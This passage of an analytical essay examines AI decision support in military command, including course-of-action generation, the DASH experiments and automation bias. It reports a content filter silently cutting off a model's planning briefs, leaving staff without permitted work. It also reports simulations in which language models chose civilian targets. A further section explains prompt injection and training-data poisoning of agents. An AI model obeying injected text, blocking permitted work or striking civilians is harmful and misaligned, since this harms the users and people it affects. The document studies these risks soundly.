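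His best example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 refused to believe a warning system that reported incoming American missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for a launch. Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more missiles than the handful on his screen. He had never seen a nuclear attack to compare the warning with, so he asked what the Americans would be trying to achieve.

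Johnson argues that limiting software to tactical work will not keep strategy in human hands, because tactical decisions have strategic effects. A false alarm that leads one unit to fire across a border can start a crisis that no politician chose. The junior officer therefore has to judge whether the software's prediction is reliable, whether acting on it is right, and whether the situation has changed enough that someone should reconfigure the system. Her superiors can watch her screen remotely and may be tempted to take over. Automating the tactical task makes her judgement more important but gives her less practice and less freedom in using it.

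Johnson's argument is persuasive about what commanders need but weaker about what they do. He notes that intuition produces biases and blind spots, and that people under stress tend to defer to machines; Petrov is famous because he was an exception. Johnson also shows the limits of software with questions very different from those Maven handles, such as when a state should sue for peace. Deciding whether two sensors have seen the same truck is much closer to pattern recognition, and software may do it better than a tired lieutenant.

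### Goldfarb and Lindsay on prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, reach a similar conclusion from economics. They define prediction as filling in missing information, which includes recognising an object as well as forecasting an event, and judgement as specifying how good or bad each outcome would be. When a good becomes cheaper, demand rises for whatever is used with it, as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. Good data and judgement are used with prediction, so they become more valuable as machine learning makes prediction cheaper.

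A little decision theory shows why better prediction cannot replace judgement. Let *p* be the probability that an object is a launcher, *L* the harm of letting a real launcher go, and *H* the harm of hitting something else. A commander who wants to minimise expected harm should strike only if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*).

The two sensors at the junction gave a probability of 77 per cent. If a wrongful strike is as bad as a missed launcher, the threshold is 50 per cent and the commander strikes. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 per cent and he holds fire. A third sensor might improve *p*, but people still have to supply *H* and *L*. They can do so in advance, as the person who set the weight in the ranking formula did, and so apply one judgement to thousands of cases. This works when the cases are alike, but when details matter,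 each prediction needs a fresh judgement and more people in the organisation have to make one.

Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), sorts military tasks accordingly.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People have the advantage: strategy, command |

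Most of what Maven does in orientation is intelligence and planning work, where Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people to spend a lot of effort guiding and auditing the software. War can also change whether a task has good data. Data on an enemy's bases may be plentiful on the first morning and out of date by the evening because the enemy has moved everything it can.

Goldfarb and Lindsay disagree with Johnson about which step involves judgement. A footnote to their article, reprinted by the website OODA Loop, equates "orient" with prediction and "decide" with judgement. On that reading, software can do most of the orienting and leave the judgement to people. Johnson, following Boyd, treats judgement as part of orientation. The barracks and the ranking weight support Johnson, because someone had judged what counts as military and what matters most before the commander had anything to decide.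 But Goldfarb and Lindsay's main argument still holds, because they expect people to choose which data to collect and which predictions to make, and those choices also come before the decision.

### The case that fusion corrects human error

Supporters of these systems argue that people orient badly without them. An officer cannot read 179 data feeds, and if she spends nearly all her time gathering data, as Cukor said his people did, she has little left for Boyd's analysis and synthesis. She will remember vivid reports, forget dull ones, and miss the connection between a report about a truck and a radio intercept, held in another building, about the same truck. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* lists the claimed benefits as better awareness of the situation and a lighter mental burden, but argues that neither is the same as a better decision.

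The supporters are probably right about finding and joining records. The jump from 15 to 77 per cent is a real gain when the sensors are independent and both alerts concern the same vehicle, and people who walk between terminals will often miss it. Johnson's objections mostly apply when the software goes on to label a site, infer an intention or rank the targets, because an overloaded officer is also less able to notice that the label is wrong.

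The evidence does not settle how these effects balance. The staff savings in the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises seem to conflict with Goldfarb and Lindsay's expectation that automation will shift human work elsewhere more often than remove it. Some of the work may have moved to engineers and data staff outside the cell, and Lindsay still maintains that such systems depend on extensive infrastructure and skilled personnel. To test orientation, researchers would have to measure how often a staff understood the situation correctly. They could plant a few false matches and outdated entries, then have officers work through the same raw reports with and without fusion.

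Shabibi found no evidence in the record of actual strikes that Maven's introduction made targeting more accurate. But his Somali cases date from the programme's early years, so they are a poor test of the fused map that came later.

### When the situation no longer resembles the training data

Snow on a tank makes its image differ from those a model was trained on, and engineers can sometimes detect this by comparing new images with the training data. Failures are harder to detect when the images look the same but their meaning has changed.

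Suppose that in the training data 80 out of 100 convoys driving at night without headlights were military, so the model gives such convoys a score of 0.8. Then a city under bombardment orders a blackout, and civilians start driving without headlights too. For every 80 military convoys without headlights, there are now 420 civilian ones. Only 16 per cent of these convoys are military, but the model still gives them a score of 0.8 because they look the same as before. An officer will probably believe the score unless she has heard about the blackout, so her judgement depends on information from outside the software.

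Engineers can retrain the model once they have enough new examples with correct labels. A supermarket gets these quickly, since the week's sales show whether its forecast was wrong. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) points out that commercial AI relies on plentiful data and many chances to train, while war is rare and full of confusion. To label new examples from war, someone has to establish who was in the convoys, possibly after a strike has destroyed them. There are no real examples of nuclear war, and Johnson notes that a model would have to learn from simulations, which reflect their designers' beliefs about how an enemy would behave.

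### Deceptive inputs

An opponent who knows how the software interprets data can shape the data it receives. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2025) applies Boyd's cycle to AI agents, programs in which a language model repeatedly gathers information and acts on it. Boyd's pilots gained an advantage by completing the cycle faster than their opponents. An agent that reads the open internet takes in text that its opponents may have written, so they can directly supply what it observes. Speeding up the cycle doesn't protect the agent from this, and it leaves less time for checking.

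Raghavan and Schneier trace the weakness to the way language models handle text. A conventional program can keep its instructions apart from the data it processes, but a language model receives both as one stream of words. A hostile document may therefore contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. If another model then summarises the document, the hostile sentence may survive in the summary, where the next analyst sees it as the system's own finding. Attackers can also place false material in training data months before anyone uses the model, which influences what Boyd called orientation before the model observes anything.

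The essay is mainly about agents connected to the web, and its claim that developers can have only two of speed, intelligence and security is more a warning than a proven limit. A classified network with vetted sensors is less exposed, but if it takes in Telegram posts, captured documents and intercepted calls, an enemy can still feed it false data by writing or staging them. Fusion helps somewhat, because an enemy who wants to fake a launcher has to fake a radio signal as well as a message. If he fakes both, the software will treat them as independent evidence and score the false target higher than it would with either one alone.

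People fall for coordinated deception too. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies invented an army group in south-east England and supported the story with dummy equipment, false radio traffic and reports from double agents. German intelligence officers compared these sources, found that they agreed, and kept expecting the main landing near Calais even after the troops had come ashore in Normandy.

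## Decide: machine-generated courses of action and the choice left to people

Once an officer accepts that the truck at the junction is a launcher, somebody has to decide what to do about it. Armed forces call a worked-out plan for this a course of action. It specifies the aircraft or ships, the weapons, the route, the timing and the support they need. Staff officers traditionally wrote two or three by hand and presented them to the commander. Software can now write dozens in seconds and rank them. The commander still chooses, but may never have seen the numbers behind the ranking.

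### How software builds and scores an option

Suppose the commander wants the launcher destroyed within two hours. The software can choose from six aircraft and ships, five weapons, eight routes and twelve departure times, or 2,880 combinations. It checks each one and discards those that break a constraint, for example because the weapon doesn't fit the aircraft or the departure is too late. Fuel is another constraint. A jet with 9 tonnes of usable fuel that burns 6 tonnes per 1,000 kilometres can fly 1,500 kilometres. That is enough for a direct round trip of 1,300 kilometres, but a 1,700-kilometre trip that avoids an air-defence battery is possible only if the software adds a tanker aircraft to the plan.

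A plan for 20 aircraft has too many possible combinations to check one by one. One common method builds the plan piece by piece and drops a partial plan as soon as it breaks a constraint. Another starts from a workable plan and keeps making small changes that improve it. This is quick, but it may stop at a plan that no small change can improve, even though a very different plan would be better.

The software also needs an estimate of how well each plan would work. If the tanker turns up 95 per cent of the time, the jet gets through 90 per cent of the time and the weapon hits 85 per cent of the time, the detour succeeds about 73 per cent of the time. When the parts of a plan affect one another, a program can simulate the mission a thousand times, with a random outcome for each uncertain event, and count the successes. A thousand runs would usually put the estimate within 3 percentage points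 of 73. But if the jet's real chance of getting through is 60 per cent, the plan works only 48 per cent of the time, and a million more runs would not correct the estimate because they would all use the same wrong assumption.

Finally, the software combines several scores into one. In this invented example, three plans have survived the checks. Each has marks out of 10 for its effect on the launcher, its speed and the safety of the crew, and

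total = 4 × effect + 3 × speed + *w* × safety.

| Plan | Effect | Speed | Safety | Total with *w* = 1 | Total with *w* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet, direct route | 9 | 8 | 3 | 63 | 72 |
| Jet, detour with tanker | 9 | 4 | 7 | 55 | 76 |
| Cruise missile from a ship | 6 | 6 | 10 | 52 | 82 |

Raising *w* from 1 to 4 reverses the order. The missile ranks above the direct flight once *w* reaches about 2.6. As with the ranking of targets, whoever sets the weight makes part of the commander's decision, here by putting a value on the crew's lives.

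The detour never ranks first, whatever the value of *w*. Yet a commander who can wait might well prefer it, since it is much safer than the direct flight and just as likely to destroy the launcher. He would find it only if he read past the top-ranked option, or if somebody raised the weight on effect as well.

Constraints can hide even more from the commander than weights do. If the safest plan would take 121 minutes, the two-hour limit removes it before scoring, and the commander does not learn that one extra minute would have spared his crew most of the danger.

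### Drafting with a language model

A search program follows every constraint that engineers have written into it, but orders and intelligence reports are in prose, and an instruction such as "avoid provoking the neighbouring state" is hard to turn into a number. A language model can take the instruction directly. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes COA-GPT, a system by Goecks and colleagues that supplies a language model with military doctrine, accepts the mission as text or an image, and returns courses of action within seconds.

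A language model lacks the search program's guarantee, so its draft may read well and still send the jet on the 1,700-kilometre detour without a tanker. Developers can have a conventional program check the fuel, timings and weapons in each draft. This catches such errors but not a misreading of the order.

The Pentagon is already trying out language models for planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a project that the Defense Innovation Unit awarded in March 2025 to a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. The system is meant to take in large volumes of operational data, draft plans and orders, and simulate courses of action automatically, at first for the American commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Drinkall distinguishes systems like this from those that only gather and display information, because planning systems influence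 which options a commander considers.

The most recent test of such drafting, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), covers mission analysis, the step just before options are developed. In this step, a staff reads all the information it has and states the problem by setting out the tasks, limits, assumptions, risks and what the commander still needs to know. *MA-Bench* tested 20 language models on ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents. Some reports were unconfirmed and some figures conflicted. Each model wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, and another language model marked them against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements that planning experts had written.

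The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Models included the answer 58 per cent of the time when a single document stated it, 49 per cent when they had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when they had to infer a judgement that no document contained. About six in ten failures were omissions. The models were much better at restating limits than at foreseeing the decisions that the situation would force on the commander. A commander who checks such a brief line by line will find few sentences to object to, and the check won't show him what is missing.

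The briefs also contained three to five wrong moves each on average, about two of them critical. For example, the experts penalised treating an uncertain attribution as a confirmed fact. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest wrong moves, 3.1 per brief, but ranked only fifth for coverage. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues combine coverage and mistakes in a weighted score, with weights from 9 points for a critical requirement to minus 9 for a critical mistake. An officer who worried more about false statements than about gaps could choose other weights and might prefer another model.

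These scores don't show whether people would do better, because the test includes no briefs written by people. Marking is also partly subjective. Four experienced planners who marked a sample agreed only moderately, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The word limit may explain some omissions, though the weakest parts of the analysis were also weak in briefs that didn't reach the limit. Scale AI, which employs most of the researchers, has a commercial interest in military planning software, but the low scores do little to promote such software.

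### The DASH experiments of 2025

The most cited evidence on complete options comes from the US Air Force, which held three two-week experiments in Las Vegas in 2025 under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Programmers from private companies and the Air Force wrote software on site for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The battle managers then tried the software in simulated combat. Each experiment covered one function from an Air Force model that divides command into about 50 decisions.

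| | DASH-1 (April) | DASH-2 (July) | DASH-3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Work out which actions are possible and permissible | Match a weapon to a target | Build full courses of action |
| Software teams | Four companies, one military | Six companies, one military | Six companies, one military |
| Claimed speed | Decisions seven times faster | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Under a minute, against about 19 for people |
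| Claimed output | Three times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options | Not stated as a multiple |
| Claimed quality | Errors on par with people | Errors on par with people | Best system 97% viable, people 48% |

In the DASH-1 experiment, US and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with new software, according to Henley (2025) in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, an official Air Force article. They dealt with more than twice as many problems in the second run, but some of the gain may have come from practice. If half the crews had used the software first, the Air Force could have separated the effect of the software from that of practice. The software drafted reports and recommendations but did not issue orders, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational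 Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that in DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A single change to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent.

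Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the experiments, was more guarded. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes, but warned that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said the software could, for example, propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The aircraft, weapon and target in such a plan all match, so a reviewer would notice the problem only if she knew how the sensor works and what the weather was like.

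The published figures for speed and number of options in DASH-2 don't agree. Generating ten options in eight seconds rather than three in 16 minutes is 120 times as fast, or 400 times as fast per option. But the experiments' director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave a factor of 16 in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Ten options is also only about three times as many as three, not the reported 30 times. Officials may have been measuring different tools or different parts of the task, but they don't say which in their statements.

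The DASH-3 experiment produced the strongest evidence for machine-generated courses of action. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which 48 per cent were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's options met the same standard.

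### How far the 97 per cent figure reaches

The Air Force ran the experiment, judged which options were viable and announced the result. The published accounts compare the best machine with typical people, and they leave out how many options the judges marked, whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine, and how the other software teams scored.

Picking the best of seven tools also favours the machine, because the top score may be partly luck. Suppose all seven were equally good, with 90 per cent of their options viable, and the judges marked 30 options from each. There would be about a three in four chance that at least one tool had at least 29 options marked viable, which rounds to 97 per cent or better. A fair comparison would test the winner again on new problems or set it against the best human crew.

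Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, but the crews forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the 97 per cent figure had also reformatted all the data and translated the narrative passages for its software. During a war, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed, and the "under a minute" figure excludes it.

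The test left out most of the difficulty that had led the software to make errors in DASH-2. Because of limits in the simulation, organisers added weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that his team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but proposing an infrared weapon for use in cloud is an error of omission and might not count as a hallucination.

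The claim about speed is safer than the claim about quality, because no plausible flaw in the experiment could explain the gap between less than a minute and 19 minutes. On quality, DASH-3 shows that a tool with carefully prepared data can outperform stressed people at an unfamiliar task. That is useful to know because stress and unfamiliar tasks are common in war, but it does not show how such a tool compares with an experienced staff on a familiar task. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

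The Air Force continued the series in May 2026 with MASH, an experiment that linked three functions. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* explains that one program recommended actions against a target, another ranked the means of carrying out each action, and a third added supporting forces to build a full plan. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that his team had needed up to an hour for one task a week earlier, and that with the tool it finished five or six. The team had also gained a week of practice by then. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the data analysis was still going on.

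Another DASH round followed in July 2026. Its scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement while the crews were working, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Ohlund described a move towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Neither official account of the 2026 rounds includes a viability rate. A rate would be harder to interpret for problems like those of July, because judges who weigh risks differently could disagree about whether a plan is acceptable.

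### Checking a menu of 30 options

Suppose a tool offers 30 options, each with a 97 per cent chance of being viable, and flaws occur independently. The chance that all 30 are viable is 0.97³⁰, or about 40 per cent, so the chance that at least one is flawed is about 60 per cent. In general, if each option is independently viable with probability *v*, a set of *n* options contains at least one flawed option with probability 1 − *vⁿ*.

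| Options that are viable | Menu of 3 | Menu of 10 | Menu of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 9% | 26% | 60% |
| 90% | 27% | 65% | 96% |
| 70% | 66% | 97% | over 99% |
| 48% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |

The bottom row uses the human viability rate from DASH-3. Three options at that rate are more likely to include a bad one than 30 from the best machine, so a long list can be an improvement. The commander carries out only one option, and one picked at random from the machine's 30 would be flawed only 3 per cent of the time.

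But he doesn't choose at random. The software puts the highest-scoring option at the top, and a flaw can raise a score. A plan that ignores cloud looks quicker and appears to use fewer resources than one that waits for clear weather or brings a second sensor. The top option would be flawed 3 per cent of the time if flaws had no effect on rank, and 60 per cent of the time if every flaw pushed its option to the top. The real figure lies somewhere between, but it can't be worked out from a viability rate averaged over all options. Testers would need to report how often the first-ranked option failed.

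The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Many of the 300 or so solutions per problem in DASH-2 probably differed only in a detail. If every option depends on the same wrong database entry, such as an overstated runway length, all of them may fail together and leave the commander without a sound alternative, however long the list is.

Checking 30 options at two minutes each would also take an hour, about three times as long as the crews in DASH-3 took to write their own. A reviewer would therefore probably check the first few and trust the software's ranking of the rest. Programmers can automate some checks, such as a rule that rejects infrared sensors in cloud, but only for mistakes they already know about.

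### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have had language models play governments or commanders in a simulated crisis to see which actions they choose. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) concludes from recent studies of this kind that current models can generate strategic responses and evaluate how a crisis might escalate. The ability to generate a response does not establish that a commander should want it, because a feasible plan can still be unlawful or reckless.

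Drinkall ran 90 multi-turn simulations in which language models acted as opposing nations, and counted how often they chose civilian targets. He also assigned simulated casualty values to attacks to measure how much civilian harm the models tolerated. He used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, which were current or recent then but are now well behind the newest models.

All three models chose civilian targets in some simulations, contrary to the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilian from military objects. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Part of that rise may come from the set-up, because each side was responding to another language model and one harsh move could lead to the next. The result therefore does not establish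 that a model would escalate against a restrained human opponent.

Drinkall also wanted to know whether a model treats similar crises differently depending on where they happen, so he set the simulations in three regions. If he divided the runs evenly, each model had ten per region, enough to reveal a large bias but not a small one. The models chose from a catalogue of actions that he had written, and they would presumably have hit fewer civilian targets if the catalogue had included fewer. He does not claim that his figures predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

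Even so, the difference between the models matters to buyers. Drinkall argues that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. This choice has much the same effect as setting *w* in the launcher example, except that a planner can read *w* and change it. How much a language model's choices favour speed over civilian lives depends on billions of numbers fitted during training, and a buyer can only estimate it by running tests like Drinkall's.

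Newer models still have trouble with political limits on the use of force. In one MA-Bench scenario, the United States protects Cuban civilians with a no-fly zone and separately prepares plans for regime change, which would require a further decision by the national leadership. The experts wanted the brief to keep the protection mission separate from these plans, because mixing them would support Russian and Chinese claims that protecting civilians is a pretext for invasion. They classed this as a judgement the model has to infer, and the 2026 models succeeded on such judgements only a third of the time.

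Safety filters can cause a different kind of failure. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that a content filter cut off Claude Fable 5.1's briefs mid-sentence, without a refusal message, in two of the ten crises. It cut off every brief in one and four of five in the other. A staff that depended on the model would have to write the analysis itself at short notice, perhaps with less practice than before.

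### What is left for people to decide

In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes what he calls the human-on-the-loop arrangement, in which the computer makes all the recommendations, sorts them and puts them in sequence, and the person "will then just make some final decisions". By the more common definition, that person is still in the loop, because nothing happens without her approval. But she did not write the options, and she may not know why the software left others out.

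Part of her work moves to the period before the crisis. Brehmer began his loop with a mission, and a scoring program needs that mission expressed as numbers. In DASH-2, according to Ohlund, the software ranked its recommendations by the commander's intent, so somebody had to translate that intent into a form the software could use. Few commanders could say offhand whether crew safety deserves a weight of 1 or 4, but they can more easily judge the results. If a planner varies the weight and finds that the missile becomes the top-ranked option at 2.6, she can ask the commander whether he would accept a lower chance of destroying the launcher to keep a crew out of danger.

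A battle manager who receives the software's options often prepares a choice for somebody else. Ohlund points out that she has no authority to order a cyber operation or the use of a satellite, so she packages the options for a general who does. The general then chooses from options that both the software and she have already narrowed. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, called some of the machine's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Using such a plan means correcting it, which depends on knowing which 20 per cent is wrong. Whether she would overrule a first-ranked plan she distrusted is a separate question.

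The software sometimes suggests options that people overlook. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. The DASH-2 tools made him consider space, naval and cyber systems. He said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. A tool may therefore be most useful to him when it suggests unfamiliar options, which he is least able to check.

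The hardest gap to notice is one the software's designers built in. In the launcher example, all 2,880 combinations include a weapon because the programmers defined an option as an attack. An experienced officer might prefer to leave the launcher alone, follow it with a drone and find the depot where its crew reloads. Changing the weights would not bring that plan to the top, because it is not on the list. To think of it, she has to ask what the commander hopes to achieve by destroying the launcher, and it helps to ask before she opens the menu.

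The same thing happens in business. After a storm, an airline's software may propose which flights to cancel by weighing cost, delay and stranded passengers. If its designers allowed only for moving aircraft and crews, it won't suggest hiring coaches for a two-hour journey by road. The airline can usually count the consequences the next day and add coaches to the program, but the officer who destroys the launcher will probably never learn where the depot was.

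## How often people catch a machine's mistakes

An officer who distrusts the software's top-ranked plan can reject it. How well people use this power depends on how often they switch to wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, an experiment published in 2026, measured both. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, and in one version of the test, software alerted them when its answer differed from theirs. Participants who had been right switched to the software's wrong answer 16 per cent of the time, while those who had been wrong kept their answer 41 per cent of the time.

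Measuring only how often reviewers follow wrong advice, or only how often they accept correct advice, is misleading. A reviewer who ignores the software never follows its wrong advice but also misses every correction it could have given her, while one who accepts everything gets all the corrections along with all the mistakes.

Some machine mistakes never cause a disagreement because the person makes the same mistake. In the face-matching experiment, participants' own first answers were wrong in 26 per cent of the cases that the software got wrong, but in only 11 per cent of those it got right. Their final answers were right in about 62 per cent of the cases where the software was wrong, and wrong in about 4 per cent of those where it was right.

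### Cadets and civilians on the same task

The most direct evidence on future officers comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which reports a May 2025 survey of cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Of the 529 cadets invited from a compulsory course, 236 completed the survey for a little course credit. The paper compares them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

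Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had a guide to the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. After they answered, a supposed team member usually offered its own identification. This adviser was either an algorithm or a human analyst, and the survey described it as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants then confirmed or changed their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

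| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched after advice from an algorithm | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Switched after advice from a human | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Switched when the adviser was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Switched to an algorithm's wrong answer, share of all easier rounds with an algorithm | 9.0% | 3.9% |
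| The same, share of rounds where the algorithm was wrong (modelled) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets changed their answers about 40 per cent less often than the public. They switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to the public. Neither group cared much whether the adviser was a person or a program. Elsewhere the paper gives overall switching rates of 23 per cent for the public and 14 per cent for the cadets. These are about twice the rates in the table, and the paper does not reconcile them, but the relative difference between the groups is similar in both sets of figures.

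For automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used only the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the guide. The widely quoted 9.0 and 3.9 per cent are shares of all such rounds with an algorithm, including those where the algorithm was right and there was no mistake to follow. The last row of the table is more informative, but it still includes people whose first answer was already wrong and who so agreed with the algorithm. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, then among people who had been right, about 35 per cent of the public and about 11 per cent of the cadets gave up their answer when the algorithm contradicted it.

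The study's figures for algorithm aversion are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that the public "rejected" correct advice in 45.1 per cent of rounds and the cadets in 44.4 per cent. Since the advice was right only about half the time, both groups would have had to reject almost nine out of ten correct identifications. The count almost certainly includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer. The study therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that people reject right advice more often than they follow wrong advice.

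Rejecting a machine's correct advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

### What the difference may owe to training

Kahn and colleagues infer that military education and exposure to AI can help officers judge when to rely on software. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and they expect to use it in their careers. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the public but less likely to believe it is more accurate than humans, which is consistent with their greater attention to testing.

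The researchers say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, and the cadets included more men and more students of science and engineering than the public sample did. The cadets also took the survey three years later, when chatbots had become common. The public's practice score was barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex and knowledge of AI. But none of these factors predicted who followed wrong advice, so the study offers no direct evidence that knowing more about AI protected the cadets.

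Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). The headline's claim is stronger than the study's evidence. An academy could test that claim by giving the course to a randomly chosen half of its cadets and comparing the two halves on the same task.

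The public's answers came from a larger experiment that did measure people's knowledge of AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They measured each person's background in AI with a quiz and questions about what the person had heard, used and programmed. People with the least background switched their answers after an algorithm's advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

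Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experts know its limits. The cadets fit this account, since their background scores were well above the public's.

However, these percentages count all switches, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a lower rate among experts could mean fewer mistakes or more stubbornness. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about half to almost 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. That suggests that knowledge helped people tell good advice from bad, though people with more background may have differed in other ways too. The sample also included few real experts, as only 25 of about 9,000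 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

### Advice that people cannot check

People follow wrong advice far more often when they have nothing to check it against. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two simulated drone-strike experiments, one with 135 people at a university and one with 423 people online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. After a robot agreed or disagreed with them, they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

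The robot gave random advice. It had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its advice had nothing to do with the images. Their initial identifications were correct in 72.1 per cent of all trials in the first experiment and 65.0 per cent in the second. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3 and 67.3 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell to 53.8 and 41.3 per cent.

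A robot that disagrees at random with somebody who is right 72 per cent of the time will be wrong in about 72 per cent of its disagreements. Participants would have done better to ignore it, but they never learned which answers were correct, so they could not know this. Those who switched had been less sure of their first answer than those who kept theirs, with average confidence of 49 out of 100 compared with 66 in the first experiment. Taking advice when unsure is reasonable, but they wrongly assumed that the robot knew more than they did. In the second experiment they rated its ability at the task 3.8 out of 5, and their own 2.9.

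The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment people reversed 67.9 per cent of their identifications for a robot with a face and gestures, and 65.1 per cent for a machine that showed its answer in a text box. They were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, so the mention of killing children in the instructions did have some effect.

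Holbrook and colleagues didn't test a human adviser, so their results may reflect ordinary deference to a second opinion. The aircraft experiment suggests they do, because its cadets and civilians treated advice from people and algorithms much alike. Participants in that experiment could also compare the picture with a guide, which probably explains much of why they switched to wrong advice less often. An imagery analyst who can open last month's photograph of a building can make a similar comparison, while an officer who sees only the label "barracks" is more like a participant trying to remember a symbol.

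Experts follow wrong advice too, though less often. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate in front of them. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in 7 per cent of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one. Earlier studies of other medical tasks had found rates between 6 and 11 per cent.

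When answers are numbers, people can also follow advice part of the way. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice,

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

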